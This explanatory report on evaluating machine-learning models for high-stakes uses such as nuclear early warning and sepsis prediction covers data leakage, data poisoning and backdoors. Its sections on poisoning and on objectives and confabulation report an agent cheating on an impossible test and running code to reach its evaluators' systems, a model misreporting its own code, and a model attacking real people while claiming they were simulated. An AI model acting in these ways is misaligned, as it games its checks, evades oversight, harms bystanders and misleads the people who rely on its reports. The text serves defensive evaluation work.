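Leakage can be hard to spot because it causes no visible failure. Signs include unusually high accuracy, very smooth learning curves and a lack of confusion between categories, according to *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026). The review *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) found that studies with more leakage reported higher accuracy. In tissue-image analysis, *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found that the highest scores on two tests came from models whose training data shared over 90 percent of cases with the test. For some other models, the audit found no overlap but could not rule it out, because their training data had no case identifiers or their developers had not disclosed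 the sources.

Two satellites observing a refinery fire for six hours might produce dozens of nearly identical recordings. If the developers split the archive at random, some of these will end up in both the training set and the test set. They should keep all recordings of one event in the same set, and still search for near-copies across the two. *bioLeak* (2026) found nearly identical biological samples in supposedly separate studies, so even holding back a whole study did not guarantee an independent test.

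### Age of the training data

If the warning model's newest training data are from 2020, refineries built since then will probably show up as clusters of false alarms. Missing data on a new missile whose engine burns differently are more dangerous, because the gap may cause no errors until someone fires one.

Developers can detect the effects of outdated data by scoring the model separately on each year's recordings, or by training it on older years and testing it on the latest one. They need to keep the years separate because shuffling them together hides these effects. Correcting labels doesn't fix outdated data. Volkov and colleagues point out that ImageNet's pictures date from 2012 and may no longer represent some kinds of object. But an assessor shouldn't reject recordings only because they are old, since a test launch from the 1990s may be the only recording of a missile still in service.

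Retraining on recent recordings is the obvious remedy, but the duty officer checks only the events that the model flags. If the model misses a launch and the archive automatically labels every unflagged event harmless, the next version will learn to repeat the error. Somebody has to check a sample of the unflagged events too.

### Stale records fed to a sound model

A model trained on excellent data can still give a wrong answer if the data it receives in use is incomplete or out of date. The warning software might compare each heat source with a register of known industrial sites. If a new refinery is missing from the register, a fire there looks more suspicious than it should. If a closed refinery is still listed, a real launch nearby may look like an industrial fire. A targeting model could identify a building correctly and still recommend striking it because a database lists the building's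 former use.

Tests on archived data seldom catch an out-of-date register, because the register stored with the old recordings was correct when the sensors made them. Retraining won't fix the problem either. An assessor can correct the register and run the same event again. If the answer is now right, the live data were probably at fault. If it is still wrong, the training data or the model needs closer examination.

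A file's date can be much newer than the data in it. A program that copies the register every night gives it a new date, even if nobody has inspected a site for six years. Each entry needs the date when someone last confirmed it, and a named person who must update it when the site changes. Live sensor readings need similar checks, because a broken link that keeps repeating its last reading looks the same as a night when nothing happens.

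### Attacks that have never happened

Checking a dataset cannot supply recordings of a nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. In a January 2025 debate covered in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025), Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued that AI could give leaders more time to think by analysing incoming data faster. The defence analyst Paul Scharre replied that the lack of training data made AI unfit for nuclear command, and he expected it to fail in the unfamiliar conditions of a nuclear crisis. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) reported after a workshop that nuclear command systems already use AI, mainly in early warning and signals processing.

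Scharre's broader claim that AI cannot respond to novel conditions now looks too strong, given the weather results. But an AI forecaster learns from decades of real weather, and the next day's weather shows whether its forecast was right. A model meant to detect nuclear attacks has neither advantage. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, expects that developers would have to build such a model's dataset largely from synthetic data, which comes from simulations or other artificial sources.

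UNIDIR's *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2023), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists the benefits of synthetic data as novel examples, control over their details, automatic labels and lower cost. The warning system's developers could simulate the same launch in clear weather, through cloud and with one satellite not working. They would also know the right label for each simulated recording, which analysts of real events sometimes don't.

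Simulations can start from real events, too. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona in a weather model. The resulting storm took a path like Hurricane Sandy's but had a central pressure over 20 hectopascals lower, a sign of greater intensity. Developers could similarly alter recordings of missile tests instead of inventing every attack from scratch.

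Every synthetic example contains the simulator's assumptions, which may be wrong. If the simulator's designers assume that an attack begins with at least 50 missiles from known silos, the model may learn that a launch of three missiles from a submarine is harmless. The training labels would be perfect, and the model would pass any test from the same simulator. UNIDIR warns, in a report on a later seminar, that synthetic data can worsen some of the problems it is supposed to solve.

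If all the attacks in the archive are simulated and all the harmless events are real, the model can get nearly perfect scores by learning to recognise simulated recordings, which may lack some of the sensor's noise. The audit of scanned documents found a similar shortcut. When researchers removed the identification codes printed on test pages, models trained on the collection lost accuracy, but models that had never trained on it generally became slightly more accurate. The warning system's developers should therefore simulate harmless events too, and add realistic sensor noise to everything they simulate.

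They should also report results on real and simulated launches separately. Suppose a test contains 480 simulated attacks and 20 real test launches. The model detects 479 of the simulated attacks and 16 of the real launches, so it meets the required 99 percent with 495 out of 500. But it detected only 80 percent of the real launches, and because there were so few, the true rate could plausibly be between 56 and 94 percent. A second team could build another simulator with different assumptions about the attack and test the model on that. A poor result would show that the model depends on the first simulator, but even after a good result, both teams' assumptions about the attack could be wrong.

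## Checking whether training data has been deliberately poisoned

The warning system's archive could pass every check for accidental errors and still contain recordings that someone altered on purpose. Data poisoning like this is harder to find than a labelling error because the attacker chooses which recordings to alter and tries to make them look normal. An assessor needs to know who could change the archive, how many recordings they would have to change, and whether anybody would notice.

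### What an attacker might want

The crudest aim is general degradation, which makes the model worse at everything. The developers would probably notice the lower test scores and investigate.

A more careful attacker might want the model to make only one chosen error, such as missing one type of missile. Suppose the developers test the poisoned model on 1,000 recordings of attacks, and it misses only the eight that show that type. Its detection rate is 99.2 percent, above the required 99 percent. Scoring each missile type separately would expose the fault, unless the attacker had also changed the labels on those eight recordings.

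A backdoor is even harder to find because it affects the model's output only when its cue appears. In the warning system, the cue might be an odd pattern in the sensor signal that makes the model give any event a low score. If none of the test recordings contains the cue, the developers can't detect the backdoor by testing, however many recordings they use.

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, found that a model's ordinary accuracy reveals little about whether it has a backdoor. Tamang planted backdoors in small image classifiers by poisoning part of their training data. Some of the classifiers checked chest X-rays for pneumonia, and others sorted everyday photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 collection. In the table, "backdoor success" is the share of cue-carrying test images that the model put in the attacker's chosen category.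 All figures are averages over five runs.

| Training images poisoned | X-ray accuracy | X-ray backdoor success | Photo accuracy | Photo backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 2.9% | 77.9% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 86.9% | 98.9% | 76.8% | 91.7% |
| 5% | 86.2% | 99.9% | 76.2% | 96.5% |
| 10% | 75.6% | 100% | 76.2% | 97.2% |

With 1 percent of the X-rays poisoned, the backdoor almost always worked, yet accuracy was slightly higher than with clean data. Accuracy fell noticeably only for the X-ray models with 10 percent poisoning, though it varied widely between runs.

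### How many poisoned examples it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that, for the backdoors it studied, an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned samples whether a language model's training set is small or large. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. That assumption was reassuring because larger models train on more text, so an attacker would have to plant more of it.

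The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. These documents were designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a particular cue appeared and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the cue as a successful attack.

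The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the 13-billion-parameter models trained on about 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share was therefore

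250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016

or 0.00016 percent. For the 600-million-parameter models, which normally trained on about 12 billion tokens, it was 0.0035 percent. If the attacker had needed that same share of the larger dataset, the number of documents would have risen from 250 to about 5,400.

Such a small share is very hard to find by reading. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest dataset held roughly 155 million documents. A reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have about a one-in-600 chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents.

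The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share for other planted behaviours. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a cue. In another, they planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model to a task, to make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In the fine-tuning experiment, this held even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

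They also checked whether the language-switching backdoor would fade. After it had become almost completely reliable, they continued training on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. They compared only three mixtures, too few to explain why the rates differed. Clean training may eventually remove some backdoors, but an assessor can't tell from this experiment how many steps would make a model safe.

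The figure of 250 is not a universal threshold either. The planted behaviours were simple, and the models were much smaller than today's leading ones. The experiments also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the realistic safety training that developers add later. Earlier studies of that question were inconclusive.

A theory published in September 2026 seems at first to contradict these results. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, found that a model's sensitivity to poisoning changes with its size and with how long it has trained. But they measured general degradation instead of backdoors. In their training runs, the damage roughly followed a power law,

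Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. When they compared models at a matched stage of training, both constants were higher for larger models. Both also drifted as a 774-million-parameter model continued to train.

The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the amount of poison decreases. Halder and colleagues proved that if the training loss varies smoothly with ε, a should generally be 2. A model trained on clean data is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so a small move away from it raises the loss very little. Their fitted exponents were not whole numbers, so some assumption of the smooth theory fails in real training.

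They suggest that rare, extreme examples are the cause, and they worked out the consequences in a much simpler model, a form of linear regression. If q describes how rare the extremes are, the exponent is q/(q + 2) when the amount of data grows only in proportion to the number of quantities the model must learn, and 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful. For q = 4, the exponents are 0.67 and 1.5. Cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would then reduce the damage by a factor of about 5 in the first case and 32 in the second, compared with 100 under the smooth theory. In the first case, an assessor who tested heavy poisoning and used the smooth theory to predict the damage from light poisoning could underestimate it about twentyfold. The link between the regression and real language models is still a hypothesis.

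The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different kinds of harm. A backdoor needs only enough examples to teach the model one rare behavior, and 250 documents in 260 billion tokens would hardly affect its ordinary performance. General degradation depends on the share of bad data, and Halder and colleagues used larger shares than backdoor studies do. The results are in some tension over the stage of training, because Souly and colleagues found that backdoors became established at similar points in training across models of different sizes. Neither paper supports a rule that poisoning below some fixed percentage is harmless.

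### Poisoned material that a model looks up later

Many systems search a database or the web while answering and base the answer on what they find. An attacker who poisons that material can mislead a model even if its training data is clean. In the warning system, an attacker could add a nonexistent refinery to the register of industrial sites to make a real launch nearby look harmless.

Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested how well AI agents notice deliberately altered data. They altered datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and made them available to the agents alongside genuine ones. They kept the altered versions in private storage so that nobody else could find them. Three agents, built on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then researched the topics in 450 runs, with instructions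 that did not mention any dataset.

The agents downloaded the poisoned dataset in 84 percent of runs. In about half of all runs, they reported its false findings without caveat. They flagged a problem in only 27 runs (6 percent), and in 23 of those they blamed a mistake in the data or methods instead of deliberate manipulation. No combination of agent and prompt had a detection rate above 14 percent.

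Asking for a more critical analysis didn't reliably improve detection, but it did make the attack succeed less often, partly because the agents were less likely to download the poisoned dataset. Some agents made the false data seem more credible. One falsely claimed that the study behind the poisoned dataset had been pre-registered, meaning that its plan was on record before it began. Others questioned the methods of the genuine dataset after reading the attacker's description of it.

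People with relevant training can struggle too. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked two PhD candidates in medicine to find the poisoned texts in a pool of 200. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of poisoned texts found with the share of flagged texts that were poisoned. A perfect score is 1.

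| Poisoned texts among the 200 | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.49 |

An annotator who flagged 21 texts and caught one of the two poisoned ones would score 0.09. The test was small, and experienced specialists might do better. But these annotators knew they were looking for poisoned texts, and a doctor reading a computer-generated summary during a busy shift would not know to look.

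Both studies concern material that a model retrieves in use, so their detection rates don't show how well anyone would spot poisoned training data. If an administrator deletes a false entry from the register, the warning model's next answer can be right, but deleting a poisoned recording from the archive doesn't undo what the model has already learned from it. A false dataset on the open web can cause both problems, because one model may retrieve it and a later model may be trained on it.

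### Controlling who can change the data

The most direct defence builds on the archive's provenance records. A program can calculate a short fingerprint of every recording on arrival and store it on a separate system. If anyone later alters a recording, its fingerprint will no longer match the stored one. This check produces few false alarms, but it can't detect a recording that was false when it arrived, or a wrong label from an analyst with permission to write labels. Those cases require a second person's approval and a log that the first person can't edit.

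Gyevnár and colleagues tested how well provenance checks work on retrieved data. They repeated their experiment, this time having each agent look for credible papers that used a dataset, examine signs of its reputation, search for statistical oddities, compare it with related datasets, and consider whether someone might have manipulated it. Detection rose from 8 percent with the basic instructions to 77 percent, and no run ended with the agent fully accepting the false findings. Telling the agents to behave like rigorous scientists raised detection to only 31 percent.

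The audit raised false alarms in only three cases, or 2 percent, when it advised against using a genuine dataset because of real oddities in the data. It didn't remove the threat completely. The agents still used the poisoned dataset in 40 percent of runs, and in about 9 percent some of the dataset's false results reached the report, with warnings.

The comparison with related datasets was the strongest predictor of a high-risk verdict, followed by the statistical oddities. A public dataset on traffic stops can be compared with others, but a secret archive of missile launches may have no related datasets. For the warning system, the nearest equivalent to a related dataset would be records from a different sensor, preferably one that another organisation maintains.

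### Screening for unusual examples

Outlier screening looks for training items that differ from the rest. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) tried it on military object detection, in which a model finds and labels vehicles in an image. Few suitable datasets were available, so the researchers built a small one from pictures of military and civilian vehicles.

In their first test, the researchers found that poisoning worked only when they altered a substantial portion of the data, which led them to question how practical the attack would be. A large share of a small dataset may be only a few hundred images, which could explain the apparent conflict with the 250-document finding. The task also differs, since an object detector has to locate each vehicle as well as name it.

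Existing screening methods performed poorly on these images, so the TNO team built its own. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary images reconstructs ordinary areas well but makes larger errors on an unfamiliar patch. The team's method separated clean from poisoned images better than the alternatives. It also needs no access to the object detector, so an assessor could use it on a supplier's data before training begins. Liezenga and colleagues describe the results as promising but say that firmer conclusions require large, representative military datasets.

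Screening for outliers is less suitable for the warning archive, because the rare recordings of missile tests are outliers too. Poisoned data can also look ordinary. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misbehave.

Checking a random sample by hand avoids the bias against rare events but easily misses small attacks. Suppose an archive holds 200,000 recordings from 20 years, and someone has altered 250 of them. The figure of 250 comes from work on language models, and a sensor model might need far more or far fewer. A random sample of 1,000 would have a 71 percent chance of including at least one altered recording. If an analyst recognised only one in ten of the altered recordings in the sample, the chance of discovering the attack would fall to about 12 percent.

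### Inspecting the model's internal activity

Poisoned examples can look normal but still affect a model differently from clean ones. While a model processes an image, its internal units produce a long list of numbers. Tamang used two established methods to compare these lists for all the training images that shared a label.

The first method finds the direction in which the lists vary most and scores each image by how far its list lies from the average along that direction. The score is ((a − m) · v)², where a is the image's list of numbers, m is the average list for the image's label, and v is the direction. The second method divides the images with each label into two clusters and flags the smaller cluster if it contains at most 35 percent of them. Tamang also combined the two results into a single score.

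On chest X-rays, the combined score had an AUC of at least 0.996 (1 is perfect) at every level of poisoning. On the everyday photographs, the AUC was about 0.97 at 1 percent poisoning and 0.96 at 5 percent. At 10 percent it fell to 0.545, little better than guessing, while the backdoor worked 97 percent of the time.

This failure is odd because more poison should be easier to find, but the 35 percent limit probably explains it. The photograph collection has ten categories of 5,000 training images each. Poisoning 10 percent of the collection moved 5,000 images from other categories into the attacker's chosen one, so half of that category was poisoned and neither cluster was small enough to flag. Counting the labels would have shown that the category had doubled in size. An assessor should run such counts even when a more sophisticated detector finds nothing.

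The number of false alarms also varied. On clean X-rays, the clustering method flagged none of the 4,708 images in any of the five runs. On clean photographs, it flagged none of the 50,000 images in three runs, but 1,731 (3.5 percent) and 1,499 (3.0 percent) in the other two. Tamang did not find out why the results varied.

At a false-alarm rate of 3.5 percent, the detector would wrongly flag about 6,900 unaltered recordings in the warning archive. Checking them at ten minutes each would take one analyst about seven months of full-time work. Even if the detector also caught all 250 altered recordings, only about one flag in 29 would be correct, and tired analysts might start dismissing the flags.

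The good X-ray results may not carry over to hospitals. The images were only 28 by 28 pixels, and Tamang used a simple, well-known type of backdoor. The methods also require the complete training set and access to the model's internal workings, which a hospital that buys a finished product may not get.

### Retraining on verified data

If an assessor finds poison, the developers can continue training the existing model on clean data or start again with a new one. Continuing takes less computation, but the language-switching backdoor faded only slowly with further training. Testing that a known backdoor no longer triggers also gives little evidence about others whose cues nobody has discovered.

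A new model trained only on verified recordings cannot learn from the poisoned ones that were deleted. This protection depends on how accurate the verification is, and it doesn't apply if the developers start from someone else's pretrained model. Strict verification could also remove old recordings with incomplete paperwork, including some of the few real missile launches, which would leave a definite gap in coverage to get rid of a backdoor that may not exist.

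An analyst could train a second model on the best-documented part of the archive and look for the cause wherever the two models gave very different scores to the same recording. Some differences would come from the smaller training set, so a disagreement would not prove poisoning. The comparison could also miss poisoning if none of the recordings contained the cue an attacker had planted.

### How likely poisoning is in a closed archive

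As militaries use more AI, they are becoming more interested in corrupting data. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that AI analysis of large amounts of data "opens the door to data corruption as a military strategy". They cite the American military's use of the Maven Smart System for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and decision-support systems that Russia, China and Israel are adopting. An enemy gains more from corrupting such a system's data when commanders rely on it more.

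*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, argues that the United States should covertly poison its adversaries' training data. It also warns that the United States must expect adversaries to do the same in return, especially against surveillance and target recognition.

The law may do little to deter poisoning. According to the Lieber Institute's *Poisoned Wells Before The War*, traditional sabotage usually has quick, visible effects on a recognisable target, such as a bridge, whereas poisoning can affect datasets that mix military and civilian information. The institute's *Attacking Big Data* adds that corrupting another state's data does not automatically break the rule against intervening in its affairs. That depends largely on whether the attacker intends to coerce the other state.

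An attacker needs access as well as a motive. A National Academies committee that studied US Air Force systems judged that the most likely risks come through cyber access to the data, the model, the software or the output. Most intruders with that access would have simpler options than poisoning the data, but poisoning could suit a patient government that wanted an error to appear only during a war.

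Calling training data "closed" can also be misleading, because outsiders may still be able to influence it. Liezenga and colleagues note that developers of military image recognition increasingly use open datasets and pretrained models because starting from scratch is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. A poisoned public dataset could therefore affect a military model without anyone breaking into a military network. An adversary can also influence the warning archive by choosing which of its launches and exercises the satellites observe.

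The risks are probably different for hospitals. More people can usually edit patient records than a missile archive, and outside companies supply many of the models, but fewer attackers would have a strong reason to corrupt one particular hospital's data. Tamang cites November 2025 guidance in which the Health Sector Coordinating Council named model poisoning as a threat and called for defences, but this is not evidence of how often attacks occur.

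These experiments cannot be used to estimate how often real attacks occur either, because the researchers poisoned the data themselves in every one. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, and Gyevnár and colleagues describe their scenario as so far unobserved. Confirming an incident would require evidence that an insider or outsider had altered a working system's data, such as an access log, the altered files and a matching change in the model. Published cases would still be an unreliable guide to the true number, because a successful backdoor may go unnoticed and a military victim would have reasons to keep an attack secret.

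A remote outsider seems unlikely to poison a well-guarded military archive in any given year. Poisoning through an insider, a supplier or an imported dataset is more plausible, though there is too little evidence to estimate its probability. An assessor can still find out how much damage one person could do. If one analyst at the warning centre can relabel several hundred recordings without a colleague's approval, the organisation should fix that before it buys a tool to detect poisoning.

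## Testing how the model fails without an attacker

The warning model can make serious errors even if nobody has tampered with the archive and every label is right. Conditions may change after training. The model may rely on a clue that merely tends to accompany launches, or its developers may have trained it toward the wrong goal. Its scores may overstate how likely it is to be right. Several of these faults seem to have affected one of the most widely used prediction models in American hospitals.

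### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes health-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong tested the Epic Sepsis Model on past records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays. The stays ran from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), and sepsis occurred in 7 percent of them. The model's AUC was 0.63 (0.5 is equivalent to guessing), much lower than Epic had reported. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, as Jercich reported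 in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study.

Epic released a second version in 2022. The first had used the same fixed weights everywhere, but each hospital trains the second on its own patients, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, using scores that the models produced live. Version 2 did better at every site:

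| Health system | AUC of version 2 | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Most flagged patients still didn't have sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, four years after the first test.

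### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Version 1 of Epic's model is an unusually clear example because its weights never changed. When Wong and colleagues used the same method to test it at all four health systems, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The difference must have come from the patients and from how each hospital treated them and kept its records. Earlier outside tests had found an even wider range, from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some of that spread may reflect differences in method.

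Three things could change for the warning system. The mix of events could change, for instance if a country builds more refineries. Attacks could become more or less likely. The same signal could come to mean something else, for instance if an adversary introduces a missile whose engine burns like a gas flare.

A change in the mix can do a lot of damage by itself. Suppose the model wrongly flags 0.05 percent of ordinary harmless events and 5 percent of gas flares. If flares make up 1 percent of events, the overall false-alarm rate is

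0.99 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.1%

or 10 false alarms a year. If flares rise to 10 percent of events, the rate becomes about 0.55 percent and the officer gets 55 false alarms a year from the same model.

Engineers can detect a changing mix of events by comparing live recordings with the archive, even before anyone has labelled the new ones. This comparison won't reveal a change in what a signal means, because the new missile's signal looks like one already in the archive. Checking a sample of unflagged events would help here too.

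### Misleading cues

A model can score well through shortcut learning, which means relying on a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has little to do with it. Version 1 of Epic's model used antibiotics as a predictor, which Wong and colleagues list as one possible reason for its poor performance. An order for antibiotics usually means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on it may look accurate on past records while flagging infections that doctors already suspect.

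To check for this, Wong and colleagues repeated the test using only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Version 2's AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each site, less than version 1's.

The warning archive could have a similar problem. If all its real launches came from three test ranges, the model might learn to recognise the ranges instead of the missiles. An assessor could take a recording of a real launch, change only its location data, and run the model on it again. If the score fell from 0.97 to 0.40, the model would probably miss launches from outside those ranges. This test requires no new launches, but it can find only the shortcuts that the assessor thinks to check for.

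### A badly chosen objective

Training reduces whatever penalty the developers choose, even if that penalty poorly matches what users need, so a model can predict its target well and still be of little use. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the 2021 researchers said that Epic wasn't wrong in its own analysis. The researchers instead disputed Epic's definition of sepsis, which used billing codes alone and which they considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

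AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can pursue a test score instead of doing the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cyber-security test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but caused no damage.

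For the warning model, the danger lies in how the penalty weighs misses against false alarms. If both cost the same and one event in a million is an attack, a model that calls everything harmless is right 99.9999 percent of the time. The usual remedy is to give the two errors different costs. If a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, the average cost is lowest when the model raises an alarm whenever

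P(attack) > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, the model should sound the alarm at a probability of about 0.1 percent. But a false alarm could start a nuclear war, and historical records don't contain the right values for the harm of a false alarm (F) or a miss (M). An assessor should ask who chose these values, since the developers may have accepted their software's defaults.

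### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In symbols,

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

for every level of confidence c. Of all the answers it gives with 95 percent confidence, 95 percent should be correct.

Suppose a model is right only 80 percent of the time when it reports 95 percent confidence. In 1,000 such answers, a user would expect 50 errors and get 200. Combining answers makes the overconfidence worse. Suppose two such models make independent errors, and the other evidence on a yes-or-no question is evenly balanced. If both models answer yes, their stated confidence implies odds of 361 to 1 (19 × 19) that they are right, but the real odds are 16 to 1 (4 × 4).

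Gross overconfidence can be detected in a small number of trials. If the model were right 95 percent of the time, it would get four or more of 20 answers wrong less than 2 percent of the time. But the assessor should check each important kind of event separately, because a model can be well calibrated on average and still be badly overconfident about gas flares.

Version 2 of the sepsis model produces scores from 0 to 100, which can be misread as percentages. At Emory, only 14 percent of scores of 37 or higher were followed by sepsis later in the stay, compared with 24 percent of scores of 35 or higher at MetroHealth. A nurse who moved between the two hospitals and read the scores as percentages would overestimate the risk at both, by different amounts.

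Models can also be very confident about inputs unlike their training data. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), by Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, cites a 2015 experiment in which neural networks made high-confidence predictions about images that people could not recognise as anything. The paper treats this as a reason to require some measure of uncertainty alongside good test results.

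Even a perfectly calibrated model loses its calibration when the base rate changes. Suppose half of the warning model's training data were attacks, mostly simulated, and the model was calibrated on that mixture. On that mixture, the refinery fire's score of 0.83 means the odds of an attack are 0.83 to 0.17, or about 4.9 to 1. If only one event in a million is an attack, the odds fall to about 4.9 in a million, or roughly one in 200,000. That is far below the average alarm's one-in-1,000 chance of being real, because 0.83 is only just over the threshold and most real attacks would score much higher.

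Developers can correct for this by adjusting the scores to match a realistic base rate. The officer's screen would then show a believable number, but the model would be no better at telling a fire from a missile.

### Confabulation

Suppose the warning centre adds a language model that drafts the duty officer's report on each alarm. The model writes one token at a time, choosing from the tokens its training made likely. No step compares the finished sentence with the centre's phone log. If most old reports include the words "second site confirms", the model may write them on a night when nobody has called the second site.

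Current models still make errors like this on engineering tasks. In November 2026, the pseudonymous researcher peralice examined how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 described its own solutions to programming problems (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). In some cases, the numbers in the model's description differed slightly from those in its code, but by enough to matter. The explanations were so convincing that peralice at first suspected the automated grader was wrong.

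A model can also make false statements about whether its actions will hurt anyone. In July 2026, during an AISI cyber-security evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

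These cases show that the fault persists, but not how often it would occur in reports on missile alarms. An assessor could measure this by having the model draft reports on several hundred past alarms and then checking every statement against the logs. The assessor should give both the share of statements that are false and the share of reports that contain an error. If 1 percent of statements are false and each report contains 20 statements, about 18 percent of reports will contain at least one false statement, assuming the errors are independent.

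### What a run of flawless tests can prove

Suppose a model passes n tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

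The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. An assessor therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a miss to show that the miss rate is below one in 1,000. One miss raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Flawless trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

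The warning system has to detect 99 percent of attacks, so its developers would need 299 real launches without a miss. At 12 test launches a year, that would take 25 years. The archive has only 20 such launches, and even if the model had caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

False alarms are much easier to measure because harmless events are plentiful. The developers could run the model for a year without sending its alarms to the officer, and score it on 10,000 real events. Wong and colleagues did something similar with version 1 of the sepsis model, which kept producing scores in the background after version 2 took over the alerts. If the warning model raised 10 false alarms in that year, its long-run average would probably be between 5 and 18 a year. An assessment could therefore produce a good estimate of the false-alarm rate but almost no direct evidence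 about misses.

A demanding test can also fail a good model. A model whose true miss rate is exactly one in 1,000 has only a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a miss. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need a miss rate of about one in 28,000. Developers may be tempted to adjust the model after each failure and run the same test again. If five successive versions all had a miss rate of one in 1,000 and were tested on separate sets of 3,000 independent trials, at least one would have a 23 percent chance of passing. Reusing the same trials would make a pass less reliable, since developers could tune each version to them.

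Simulation makes it easy to run 3,000 trials but harder to say what they prove. The 3/n rule requires independent tests. If engineers make 100 variants of each of 30 launches, a model that handles one variant will probably handle the others. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of variants of each launch and r is the correlation between their results. With r at 0.5, the 3,000 trials are worth about 59, so the bound on the miss rate is roughly 5 percent instead of 0.1 percent. The formula is only a rough guide here, and r is itself hard to estimate when nothing fails.

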